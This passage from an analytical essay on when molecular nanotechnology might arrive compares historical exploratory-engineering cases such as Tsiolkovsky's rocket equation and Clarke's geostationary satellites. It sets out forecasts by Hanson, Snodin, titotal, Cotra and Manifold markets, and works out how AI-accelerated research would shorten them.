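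CBN Nano Technologies, the company that placed carbon on silicon, is a better test of what funding can do. *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* traces it to a startup already working in 2009, and says the Canadian government agreed in about 2019 to contribute C$40 million (about US$30 million). These details come from an AI summary of public information and may contain mistakes. If they are right, that contribution was more than seven times the Collaboration's whole budget, and the project took about 17 years to report its first carbon structures. The company was secretive for much of that time, so it may have had results long before it published them.

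Funding has been scarce partly because the first machines would have little commercial value. Open Philanthropy (2016), the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published notes from a workshop on building the first "molecular 3D printers". Most participants concluded that anything useful a first project could make would be easier to make by other means, such as self-assembly. More ambitious products would be harder to make, and so less likely to attract money. Chip companies could pay for each generation of chips by selling the one before, but a machine that slowly places a few atoms has few customers.

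Funding is therefore low partly because so many difficult steps come before the first valuable product. Anyone forecasting a date has to predict whether someone will pay for those steps, and most early forecasters didn't. A near-human AI could make research labour cheap, so that a long project with nothing to sell would cost less.

### Where exploratory engineering was right

The rocket and satellite calculations that Epoch AI cites had a much better outcome. Tsiolkovsky's argument of 1903 rests on one equation:

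Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed a rocket gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at launch, and m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Hydrogen burned with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when empty. Gunpowder gives about 1 kilometre per second, so the rocket would have to weigh 12,000 times as much at launch as when empty. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without building anything.

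As with nanotechnology, the length of the delay in rocketry depends on the endpoint. Epoch AI's figure of 41 years runs from Tsiolkovsky's calculation to 1944, when a German V-2, which burned alcohol, reached space and fell back. The first satellite came 54 years after the calculation, and the first successful flight of a hydrogen-fuelled rocket came after 60.

Clarke proposed in 1945 to put three satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where an orbit takes one day and a satellite stays over the same place. Together they could relay signals to nearly the whole world. The first satellite in such an orbit flew 19 years later. Clarke was right about the orbit, but he expected the satellites to have crews. Crews became unnecessary once transistors replaced unreliable vacuum tubes.

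Both men worked out what was possible without giving a date. Drexler did the same in *Nanosystems*, whereas the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made a ten-year forecast. *Nanosystems* is 34 years old, which is less than the 41 years in Tsiolkovsky's case, so by that standard Drexler's machines are not yet late. But two hand-picked successes can't show how often such calculations lead to a working technology.

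Epoch AI also thinks that futurists' general record "really doesn't look so bad", and Karnofsky (2022) reaches a similar view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The scoring is open to argument. One reader complained that the scorers had marked Robert Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than 50 years, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

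Forty years without an assembler should lower anyone's confidence, by an amount that depends on what they believed at the start. Suppose someone in 1986 gave a 50 percent chance that an assembler would arrive within a century, with every year equally likely. After 40 years without one, the chance of an assembler by 2086 falls to 37.5 percent, and the chance of one in the next ten years is about 6 percent. Someone who had been nearly certain that one would arrive by 2015 should revise their view much more.

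It is also hard to tell from slow progress whether a problem is difficult or impossible. In an online discussion, a physicist who had worked with scanning tunnelling microscopes said that placing atoms one at a time was a dead end for building structures of more than 200 atoms, because atoms stick unpredictably and clean surfaces soon get dirty. An opponent answered that an early ironworker could have said the same about iron, which came out of the furnace lumpy and impure and seemed impossible to shape into gears. The physicist replied that there may never be a clear moment when people learn which situation they are in.

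### Present forecasts

Hanson gave one of the few estimates that come with an explanation. In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), he guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. At a steady pace, that would leave 63 to 243 years, which he rounded up to one to three centuries. He accepted that physical law allows nanotechnology, but warned against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". One reader found his estimate reasonable for human researchers but expected machine intelligence to shorten the time.

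Ben Snodin, who studied nanotechnology strategy at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published a more detailed set of guesses in 2022. His endpoint is any nanoscale manufacturing that can cheaply make a wide range of high-performance products at great speed. He thought there was a 20 to 70 percent chance that this is possible at all. If it is, his median date was 2110. He gave a 4 to 5 percent chance of it arriving by 2040, including 1 to 2 percent for its arriving before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The other 3 percent is the product of three guesses:

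- a 16 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible
- a 40 percent chance that it then arrives between the AI and 2040

Only the last two are about nanotechnology. Snodin chose the 16 percent before the release of ChatGPT. Replacing it with 80 percent today and keeping the other two would raise the product from 3 to 16 percent, with no change in views about nanotechnology. An earlier date for AI would also leave more time before 2040, so the 40 percent should probably rise too. Any forecast that gives only a calendar year combines the question of when AI will arrive with questions about nanotechnology.

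Manifold's prediction market *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take* covers the time from the AI's arrival to the first general assembler, which at least two independent groups must confirm. It counts an AI as superintelligent if it matches or beats the best humans at every cognitive task, which is close to near-human AI. The price implies a 51 percent chance of an assembler in 181 to 365 days, 9 percent in the following year and 30 percent after more than two years.

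The market apparently has only ten traders, who bet play money. Its price implies just a 1.5 percent chance for the three months before the favoured period, which looks more like the result of one or two bets than a considered view. A blogger has nevertheless cited the market as a sign that an assembler would follow superintelligence by about a year. Another Manifold market, listed on Accrue and with 14 traders, puts the chance of a general assembler before 2035 at 32 percent.

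What a forecast counts as nanotechnology can matter as much as the date it gives. Manifold's *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* requires machinery that makes its own weight in products every three days, for no more than $1,000 a kilogram. Such machinery would transform manufacturing, but it would be about 70 times slower than the nanofactory Drexler described.

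In 2023, titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happens at all. Titotal expected machine learning to speed up some calculations and experiments, but considered mainly the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion. Some readers objected that the essay therefore has little bearing on the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's scenario.

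| Forecaster | AI assumed | Endpoint | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence | Molecular nanotechnology | No figure, but they expect the experiments to be fairly quick |
| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI | A vast population of superhuman AIs | Molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft | A year or two into the process |
| Manifold, about 10 traders | AI at least as good as the best humans | Confirmed general assembler | 51% for 6 to 12 months, 30% for over two years |
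| Manifold market on Accrue, 14 traders | Not specified | General assembler | 32% before 2035 |
| Snodin | 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Fast, cheap nanoscale manufacturing | 4–5% by 2040; median 2110 if possible |
| titotal | No intelligence explosion | Drexler's kind of nanofactory | At least 60 years at the current rate, if ever |
| Hanson | None | Full nanotechnology | One to three centuries from 2013 |
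| Drexler | AI that does much of the design | Several generations of tools, ending in atomically precise manufacturing | No date, but a long chain of steps |

Moriarty doubts that nanotechnology would work with many materials, so he could accept an early date for one product and still reject the idea of the general assembler that the markets cover.

### How much of the spread is real disagreement

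The times in the table range from six months to three centuries, but the longest assume that research continues at roughly its present pace. The next table shows how long they would be if AI sped up all of the research, including experiments. Snodin's row uses his guess that the world came about 10 percent of the way in 35 years, which leaves 315 years at the same pace.

| Forecaster | Recent pace | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster |
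|---|---|---|---|
| titotal | At least 60 years | At least 6 years | At least 7 months |
| Hanson | 100 to 300 years | 10 to 30 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Snodin | About 315 years | About 32 years | About 3 years |

Hanson could therefore accept Cotra's estimate of a year or two without changing his view of how hard nanotechnology is, if he thought AI would make research a hundred times faster. If AI made research only ten times faster, as Amodei expects for biology, their estimates would still differ by a factor of about ten. That remaining gap depends on how much AI can speed up experiments, and some of it arises because Cotra has in mind superhuman AIs that keep improving.

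Forecasters disagree about whether nanotechnology is possible, and no assumption about AI settles this. Snodin gives it a 30 to 80 percent chance of being impossible. In the Manifold market, the price of "Other", which covers both an impossible assembler and one that arrives before superintelligence, implies a probability of only 1.5 percent. If Snodin is even roughly right, any estimate of the time to nanotechnology should include a large probability that it never arrives.

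Hardly any forecasts cover an AI that only matches good researchers. Cotra, Yudkowsky and Soares assume a much more capable AI, while Hanson and titotal describe research without one. The ten-person Manifold market comes closest to covering this case.

### What expert judgement is worth

Few forecasters know both AI and nanotechnology well. Cotra forecasts AI, and Hanson is an economist. titotal simulates materials at the nanoscale for a living but claims no special expertise in mechanosynthesis. Snodin described his dates as "very made up", although he has a relevant doctorate and had studied nanotechnology for the equivalent of about nine months full-time.

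Specialists can also miss what is happening in their own field. titotal judged research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" in 2023, and a reader replied that at least two private companies were pursuing it. Three years later, one of them reported placing carbon pairs on silicon. titotal had based the 60-year estimate partly on researchers' failure to place even one pair on diamond, so this result is a reason to shorten the estimate somewhat. But most of the obstacles the essay describes come at later stages of development, including supplying the machine with carbon and energy, and building upwards without the tool getting stuck.

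People who devote years to nanotechnology usually do so because they expect it to work, which biases their forecasts towards early dates. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology is the clearest example, since its confidence came from studying the subject closely. Moriarty, unusually, joined the experiments as a sceptic.

Forecasters of nanotechnology also get almost no feedback. A weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right and can adjust the next one, but someone who predicts an assembler in 2060 may wait decades to find out. Few people have made enough such predictions for anyone to measure their accuracy.

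Predictions about smaller steps would help, as Phoenix's prediction about the bacterium did. Forecasters could give dates for an outside laboratory repeating the carbon placements, for a molecular tool that a machine recharges and reuses, and for a structure of 1,000 deliberately placed atoms with strong bonds in three dimensions. Some of these predictions could prove right or wrong within a few years. A forecaster who got several right would be more credible about the nanofactory.
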